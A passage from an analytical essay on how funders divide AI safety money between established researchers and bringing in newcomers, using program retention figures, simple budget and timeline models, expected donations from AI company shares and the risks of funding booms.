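MATS's 80 percent retention rate includes everyone who stayed in the field for any reason, while the camp's 7.9 percent conversion rate includes only people who plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The two rates therefore don't show that MATS is ten times as effective. MATS is also much more selective and often takes people who have already started in the field. Among the camp's 21 newly published researchers, the assessors gave the camp credit for eight, or 38 percent. BlueDot's comparable figure was 19 percent. If something similar holds for MATS, most of its successful alumni would have entered the field anyway, though many would have done so later or with less skill.

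### How newcomers' work compares

Someone who enters AI safety because of a grant may do worse work there than they did in their old field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of scientific papers and patents. For each paper, it measured how far the researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals they cited with those they had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This *pivot penalty* appeared in almost every field and at different career stages, even when scientists turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

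This is a warning to funders who hope that a brilliant physicist will quickly transform AI safety. But impact here mainly means citations, and a less-cited paper on an important problem can be worth more than a popular one on a minor problem. If changing fields halves the quality of someone's research but the new topic is three times as valuable, their work still becomes 50% more valuable. The penalty also depends on how far new work is from the researcher's earlier work. Someone who stays in AI safety for ten years will eventually have a record in it, so most of their later papers won't be pivots. The loss is greatest for people who come for one grant and leave. A new graduate who has published nothing has no earlier research to move away from.

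Hill and colleagues' findings are a reason to favour projects that use what the newcomer already knows, as when the Alignment Project funded economists to study incentives. They also help explain why Sempere saw better results from people with relevant experience.

Research on small companies is more encouraging about first grants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies that narrowly won and narrowly lost grants from a two-stage US Department of Energy programme. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from around 10 to 19 percent, and also increased patents and revenue. The benefit was larger for companies that had more trouble raising money. A second-stage grant of about $1 million had no such effect on venture capital. This may be partly because companies that had already found investors often didn't apply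 for the second grant.

Howell thinks the first grant worked because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology was any good. She found little sign that the award itself impressed investors. For a newcomer to AI safety, the equivalent of a prototype would be a piece of research that an employer can read, and Steiner's argument supports using small grants to fund such work. The comparison is loose, because a battery is easier to judge than theoretical alignment research. But it suggests that a funder can learn more by giving many people small grants to show what they can do than by giving a few of them a large second grant.

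### A few results that outweigh the rest

The average from a small sample of grants is a poor guide when one grant can be worth more than all the others together. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $40,000. One produces $10 million worth of benefits and each of the others produces $20,000. The average benefit is about $120,000, three times the cost. Someone who reviews 23 of these grants at random has only a 23 percent chance of including the big success. If they miss it, they will conclude that the grants produce half of what they cost. Sempere also reviewed 23 grants, so even a perfect assessment of each wouldn't have shown whether the fund's strategy was good.

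The same problem applies to programmes. Apollo may account for a large part of what MATS has achieved, and a survey that counts each alumnus once gives Hobbhahn the same weight as someone who wrote a single blog post. A commenter on the audit who selects participants for ML4Good, another training programme, expects that the best three people in a group of 15 will often contribute more than the other 12 combined.

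It is also hard to predict who those three will be. The audit describes a senior researcher who revisited early impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating on a ten-point scale had hardly changed, but individual ratings had commonly moved by more than a point. Of the two people who turned out best, one had originally seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. This supports giving chances to more people than the obvious favourites, though it is one person's judgement.

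Successes are also more likely to be reported than failures. MATS's reports name founders of new organisations, but people who spent a grant on an idea that didn't work have little reason to write about it. Funders could correct some of this bias by asking every recipient for a short final report and publishing the results without names.

Even a complete record of the early grants would describe a field very different from today's. When LTFF funded Miles, few people were making videos about AI alignment, and newcomers had many unstudied research questions to choose from. One of Arb's directors recalled that AI Safety Camp accepted about 80 percent of its applicants in 2018, because nearly all of them were serious about the subject. A newcomer in 2026 has far more courses, mentors and earlier research to learn from, but competes with around 2,000 people finishing research fellowships that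 year.

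## Dividing a budget between present work and growth

The people finishing fellowships in 2026 will need someone to pay them. Helping even more people enter the field makes sense only if the field can employ them now or will be able to soon.

### Scarce people and scarce money

In the simplest model, the field's output is the smaller of two numbers, the people who can do good work and the posts that funders can pay for:

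output = min(N, M / c).

Here N is the number of able people, M is the money available each year, and c is the yearly cost of employing one person, including computing and office space. The table assumes 1,000 able people who each cost $200,000 a year.

| Money per year | Posts it pays for | People at work | Gain from one more able person | Gain from another $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150M | 750 | 750 | none | one person's work |
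| $200M | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | none |
| $250M | 1,250 | 1,000 | one person's work | none |

With $150 million, 250 able people have no funding, and training another only adds to that number. With $250 million, 250 posts are empty, and a newcomer can fill one immediately. At exactly $200 million, there is just enough money to fund everyone available, so a funder who wants to expand the work has to pay for both a new person's training and their post.

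Real fields are less rigid. When money is short, a newcomer who is better than the weakest person already employed can still add something by replacing them, if employers notice. But if the newcomer would produce 1 unit of work a year and the person they replace produces 0.8, the field gains only 0.2. Some people also work unpaid or for half their usual salary until a grant arrives.

Different jobs can be in different rows of the table at the same time. Given the shortage of generalists, a funder could waste money training another junior researcher in a month when a good programme manager would be worth a full year of work to somebody.

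Mentoring is a third limit. When there are more newcomers than mentors can take on, adding newcomers or grants doesn't help, but one more mentor could allow three people to start work. If those three are half as productive as an experienced researcher, and the mentor gives up 30 percent of their own research, the field gains 3 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 researcher-years each year.

Each extra dollar also tends to achieve less than the last, because funders pay for the best opportunities first. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that research grows in proportion to yearly spending raised to the power 0.3, so twice the spending produces only 23 percent more growth. If spending on new people follows the same curve, the best share for growth, g, satisfies

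g / (1 − g) = v^(1/0.7),

where v is how many times more valuable growth would be than present work if each got half the money. When v is 1, the budget splits evenly. When v is 2, growth should get 73 percent, and when v is a half, 27 percent. A funder who is sure that growth is twice as valuable should therefore still want more than a quarter of the money to go to present work.

This applies to the whole field's budget, so a small donor can reasonably give everything to whichever use the large funders neglect. Since Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money, other donors should first look at how it divides its funding between present work and growth.

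### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that the value of a year's work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) depends heavily on when someone does it. People foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong approach, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

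Some work is worth more when done early. Changing a field's direction helps more before people have spent years going the wrong way, and a skill is useful for longer if someone learns it young. Recruiting can also compound. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later, but that this effect would shrink once the people easiest to interest had joined and growth levelled off. He also warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

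He therefore recommended more growth and planning over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. His main assumption was that most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which experts' median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024. Funders who still accept his schedule should now be moving money from growth to research, and those who expect dangerous AI before 2040 should have started sooner.

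Ord also saw reasons to do some research early. Early research shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility, and gives new people something to join. Some research has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Owen Cotton-Barratt also argued to him that if the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each will have made a larger difference. Funders should therefore pay for some research now in case they have less time than they expect.

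Sempere, who graded the LTFF grants, also worked with Phil Trammell on a mathematical version of this problem. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, describes a social movement that can use people and money for direct work or for recruiting, and can also invest its money. The main result holds for a "patient" movement, which satisfies

δ < r − γη.

Here δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future, including the yearly risk that a catastrophe or a loss of its money ends its work. The variable r is the return on investments, γ is the growth rate of labour productivity, and η measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. With r at 5 percent, γ at 2 percent and η at 1, the movement is patient only if δ is below 3 percent.

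Under the assumed returns to recruiting, a patient movement eventually reaches a constant size, with newcomers only replacing the people who leave. Its spending keeps growing, and almost all of it eventually goes to either recruiting or direct work, depending on where money is the better substitute for people. If it goes to recruiting, the movement looks a little like a Ponzi scheme, although some members still do direct work.

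Someone who sees a 10 percent chance each year that AI will make further safety work pointless isn't patient in this sense, so the long-run result doesn't apply to them. The model also leaves out a movement's ability to lower δ by preventing a disaster, which is what AI safety funders are trying to do. But it did change the pair's view of the ratio of money to people in effective altruism. Trammell had argued in 2020 that this ratio would fluctuate. They now find it plausible that money will keep becoming more plentiful relative to people, which would make someone who does the work more valuable compared with someone who donates.

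Cook and Corlouer built their model specifically for AI safety. One funder controls all the money and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The rest earns interest. When artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) arrives, the chance that things go well depends on how prepared the field is, following an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation helps most when the field is somewhere between hopelessly unprepared and almost certain to succeed, and achieves little at either extreme.

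The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent. If AGI is close, there is no point in saving money. If AGI is far away and safety is hard, a funder can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

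The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. When it came out in October 2022, it put the wealth of effective altruism's donors at about $32 billion, of which Sam Bankman-Fried supposedly had $17 billion. FTX collapsed the next month. Overestimating the donors' wealth was a serious error, because the model gives a much lower rate of spending with a tenth of the starting money.

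Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it accounts poorly for research by people outside the movement. If outsiders will do most of the necessary work anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters. This weakness is more troubling now that most safety papers at large machine-learning conferences have no visible link to a safety funder.

The model's choice between research and influence isn't the same as the choice between present work and growth, because it counts skilled researchers as part of the stock of research and some community-building as influence. The model is therefore better evidence for spending quickly than for any particular division of the budget. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimates the value of learning that a forecast was wrong. A funder who was nearly certain of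 medium timelines gains 40 percent, by the model's measure of success, from switching to short ones and spending accordingly. Switching from short timelines to medium ones gains 20 percent.

### How long a newcomer has to work

A funder can compare the two uses directly by asking how many years of useful work a newcomer must do before paying for their entry beats paying an established researcher today. The answer is

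years needed = (E / c) / (q − u).

E is the cost of adding one person who stays, c is the yearly cost of an established researcher, and q is the newcomer's productivity compared with that researcher's. The newcomer will also need a salary later, and u is what that money would otherwise achieve each year, in the same units as q.

In the earlier invented example, each lasting net entrant costs $400,000, which would also pay for two years of work by an established researcher at $200,000 a year. If the newcomer is half as productive as that researcher and the money for their salary would otherwise sit unused, they need four years to match that work. If the salary money could otherwise have produced a quarter of a researcher-year annually, they need eight. If it could have produced half, they never catch up. So the scarcity of money when the newcomer needs a salary matters as much as its scarcity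 today.

The next table assumes that the money for later salaries has no better use and that the newcomer stays until a fixed deadline, after which safety work no longer matters. The numbers are researcher-years of work, and anything above 2 beats paying established researchers now.

| Years until the deadline | One year of training, half as productive | One year of training, equally productive | Three years of training, equally productive |
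|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9 | 7 |

Funding new entrants is clearly better than funding present work if ten years are left, and at best equally good if three are left. Someone who needs three years of training does no useful work before a three-year deadline, however good they would have become, so a funder with short timelines should much prefer a machine-learning engineer to a first-year student.

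But nobody knows the deadline. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that it arrives. A newcomer with one year of training then does an average of

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

years of useful work, or 2 researcher-years if they are half as productive. They break even, although there is an even chance that the deadline comes within about three years. The small chance of a long career makes up for the large chance of a short one. At 30 percent a year, the newcomer produces only about 1.2 researcher-years and the established researcher is the better choice. Cotton-Barratt's point favours the established researcher further, because present work matters most if the deadline comes early.

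The cost of bringing in a new researcher can affect how a funder should divide the budget more than AI timelines do. At $30,000 per new researcher, the top of Holton and Yagudin's main range for AI Safety Camp, a newcomer who is half as productive as an established researcher needs less than four months of useful work to break even. If the full cost were three times as high, they would still need less than a year. A funder who expects very short timelines can therefore still fund cheap programmes for people who are nearly ready to do research.

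Grants that only bring someone into the field sooner can pass the same test. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he would probably have entered the field eventually, but he credits a career grant and a fellowship with making him useful much sooner. An extra year of work from someone half as productive as an established researcher is worth about $100,000 at the prices used here, which would cover one of the $80,000 grants in the earlier example. The grants would not be worth their cost if most recipients arrived only a few months early.

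### If AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that newcomers' work will stay valuable until the deadline. In the 2026 discussion below Bergal's essay, one commenter suggested that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability, because by the time they have learned enough to do something useful, a better AI system will be able to do it. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

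Another commenter objected that very little of people's impact in AI safety comes from research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation and what might be done about it. They also thought able newcomers would use AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, and so wouldn't need five years of experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed that the argument is much weaker for policy and communications. But a newcomer who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors, and may end up managing AI agents in a job that another agent could do.

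Someone else in the discussion said that most field-building still looks very good on short timelines, because people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. They made a partial exception for work with high-school students, but another reader replied that some of those students also become useful within a year.

Both sides could be right, depending on how much each newcomer costs. Suppose someone becomes useful after one year, at half the productivity of an established researcher, and AI systems overtake them two years later. They will have done as much as an established researcher does in one year. That easily justifies a $30,000 programme, but $400,000 would have bought twice as much work from established researchers. If half of all newcomers never contribute anything, the cost of each useful one doubles. The useful ones must then work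 for eight years to justify spending $400,000 per newcomer, but only about seven months to justify $30,000.

The commenter's estimate of half is a guess, and the replies rest on personal experience from years when AI systems were weaker. AI agents could either widen or narrow the productivity gap between newcomers and experienced researchers. If agents triple the output of an experienced researcher who knows what to ask for, but raise a newcomer's by only half, a newcomer who was half as productive becomes a quarter as productive. If agents mostly supply the technical skills that newcomers lack, the gap shrinks. A funder could test this by giving both groups the same safety problem, the same AI tools and a few weeks, then having other researchers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

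With AI systems that can do research, funders who can't find a qualified person could also spend the money on computing, so an unfilled post would no longer mean that people are the only constraint. People would still have to choose the problems and check the answers, which beginners usually do badly. That favours giving experienced researchers large computing budgets, and training newcomers to judge research as well as carry it out.

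In some runs of Cook and Corlouer's model, funders get a warning shortly before AGI arrives and can spend some of their savings on last-minute work. Cook and Corlouer suggest setting high returns for this period if capable AI tools are likely to be available. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money over six months improved the outcome by 36 percent. Unexpectedly, it also raised the best spending rate before the warning, so a plan to buy AI research later isn't necessarily a reason to spend less now.

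### Money paid and money expected

Much of the argument for growth in late 2026 depends on donations that haven't arrived. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the initial price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

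The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish news report from before the flotation, shareholders still had to approve the fund. Its intended recipients include non-profits and groups hit hard by technological change. It won't pay for political donations or lobbying, so it may do little for some kinds of AI safety advocacy, however large it becomes.

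Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that in November 2025 current and former employees were again able to donate shares they fully owned, though they had only a short time to decide. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, but its large endowment doesn't necessarily mean a large budget for AI safety.

| Source | Committed or donated to AI safety | Pledged or expected |
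|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M in 2025, $352M in August 2026 | over $1B in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none in 2025 | $250M in 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | total unknown | $112B at the initial share price, for all causes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | none known | about $75B in shares, for broad public benefit |
| Anthropic's other staff | total unknown | amount unknown, mostly after spring 2027 |
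| OpenAI's staff | total unknown | amount unknown |

Even Coefficient hasn't paid out all the money it has committed, since its largest grants run over several years. The figures for Anthropic also depend on its share price. At the company's valuation in February 2026, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion, a third of the pledge's value at the flotation. The pledges aren't legally binding, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Some of the money will also go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

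Still, a small part of this money would greatly enlarge the field. If the founders gave a tenth of the $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving gives annually. At $200,000 each, this could fund 5,600 posts, five times the number of people McAleese counted in the field for 2025.

An expected rise in funding favours growing the field now, because able people and new organisations take longer to arrive than money. Suppose the field has 1,000 able people, with enough money to employ 900 of them this year and 2,000 people from 2028. Someone who starts training now adds nothing at first, but can fill a post that would otherwise be empty as soon as the money arrives. If funders wait until 2028 to train people, many of those posts will stay empty for a year or more.

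Expecting new donations is also a reason to spend existing money on present work sooner. An established team that can't pay its staff in 2026 gains more from a grant now than it will when donors are competing to support it. The strongest reason to hold money back is that the new donations may never come. If they have a 60 percent chance of arriving, and a newcomer has no funded post without them, the newcomer would need to do almost seven years of work, rather than four, to justify $400,000.

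A donor can lose that bet and carry on, but the newcomer may have given up a career, as some people did before the FTX Future Fund collapsed. In the spring of 2026, before the flotation, one Anthropic employee warned against making hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on it. The flotation has since happened, but the warning still applies to decisions that depend on the donations. Funders who rely on future money when they recruit people should give them this warning.

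### Too few people to give the money away

Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". By one 2026 estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct about $30 million in their first year. At that rate, distributing another $1.1 billion a year would require about 37 more grantmakers, which could mean doubling the number worldwide.

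Coefficient's recent growth suggests that this shortage has left good projects without money. Its technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, and its yearly grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. A Coefficient grantmaker reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding every good project, its later grants should have been noticeably worse. However, this is Coefficient's judgement of its own grants, and good new projects may also have appeared in the meantime.

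In the model at the start of this section, M should therefore be the money that grantmakers can release, not what donors own. A field can have billions of dollars unspent and still be in the first row of the table, with able people who have no funding. Adding another newcomer or donor doesn't help in that case.

The shortage affects established teams as well as newcomers, but it is worse for newcomers because their grants are small. Someone who can assess 30 applications a year will direct $30 million if each is for $1 million, but only $1.2 million if each is for $40,000. Even if the small grants do twice as much good per dollar, a $1 million grant does 12.5 times as much good as a $40,000 one and takes the same time to assess. A funder with plenty of money and too few staff will therefore sensibly choose the large grants.

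Funders could hire more grantmakers, and the $30 million estimate suggests that a good one is worth far more than their salary. But good grantmakers need to understand the research and know the people, so funders would be hiring from the same small group of people who are needed as mentors and founders. Funders could also save time by letting training programmes and trusted individuals choose more of the grants, or by assessing small applications quickly and accepting more mistakes.

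New donors could get around the shortage by assessing projects themselves. An Anthropic researcher who knows interpretability well may be able to judge in an hour a proposal that would take a generalist a week. But such donors will mostly know people like themselves, so their money may not help policy researchers and outsiders. Some people also worry that donors whose fortunes come from AI companies will favour technical research over campaigns to restrain those companies.

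### When funding stops growing

Biomedical research has already had a sudden funding boom. Congress roughly doubled the National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003, and then growth slowed sharply. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found that the rapid rise and slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers, particularly younger ones.

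This can happen even if the budget never falls. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and each of its grants pays $1 million a year for four years. While the budget is steady, the funder has already promised $75 million of each year's money to earlier grantees and can start 25 new grants. The budget then rises by $20 million a year until it reaches $200 million, and stays there.

| Year | Budget | Already promised | New grants |
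|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | $100M | $75M | 25 |
| First year of growth | $120M | $75M | 45 |
| Fifth and last year of growth | $200M | $135M | 65 |
| Next year, no growth | $200M | $155M | 45 |
| Next year, if the budget falls by 10% instead | $180M | $155M | 25 |

When the budget levels off after a period of growth, the number of new grants falls by almost a third. If the budget instead falls by 10 percent, new grants fall by over 60 percent. Meanwhile, people who started training during the boom keep applying. If 130 people apply in the last year of growth and 150 the year after, an applicant's chance of a grant drops from 50 to 30 percent, or to 17 percent with the cut. Established grantees keep their funding until their grants end, so the drop mostly affects newcomers.

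AI safety could be more vulnerable than biomedicine because so much of its expected money depends on a few companies' share prices. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares early and spreading the proceeds over several years. A funder who pays for someone's entry could also set aside a year's salary for them. At the prices used earlier, that would reserve another $200,000 for each lasting entrant. In the worst case, where all of it is spent supporting newcomers who produce nothing that year, a newcomer half as productive as an established researcher would need six years of useful work instead of four to justify the spending.

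Freeman and Van Reenen thought funding agencies should favour younger researchers because people learn by doing research, and younger people have more years left to use what they learn. An AI safety funder who expects decades of work ahead has the same reason to protect newcomers when money is tight. A funder who expects only three more years of work has little reason to, because experienced researchers and newcomers would then have equally long careers left.
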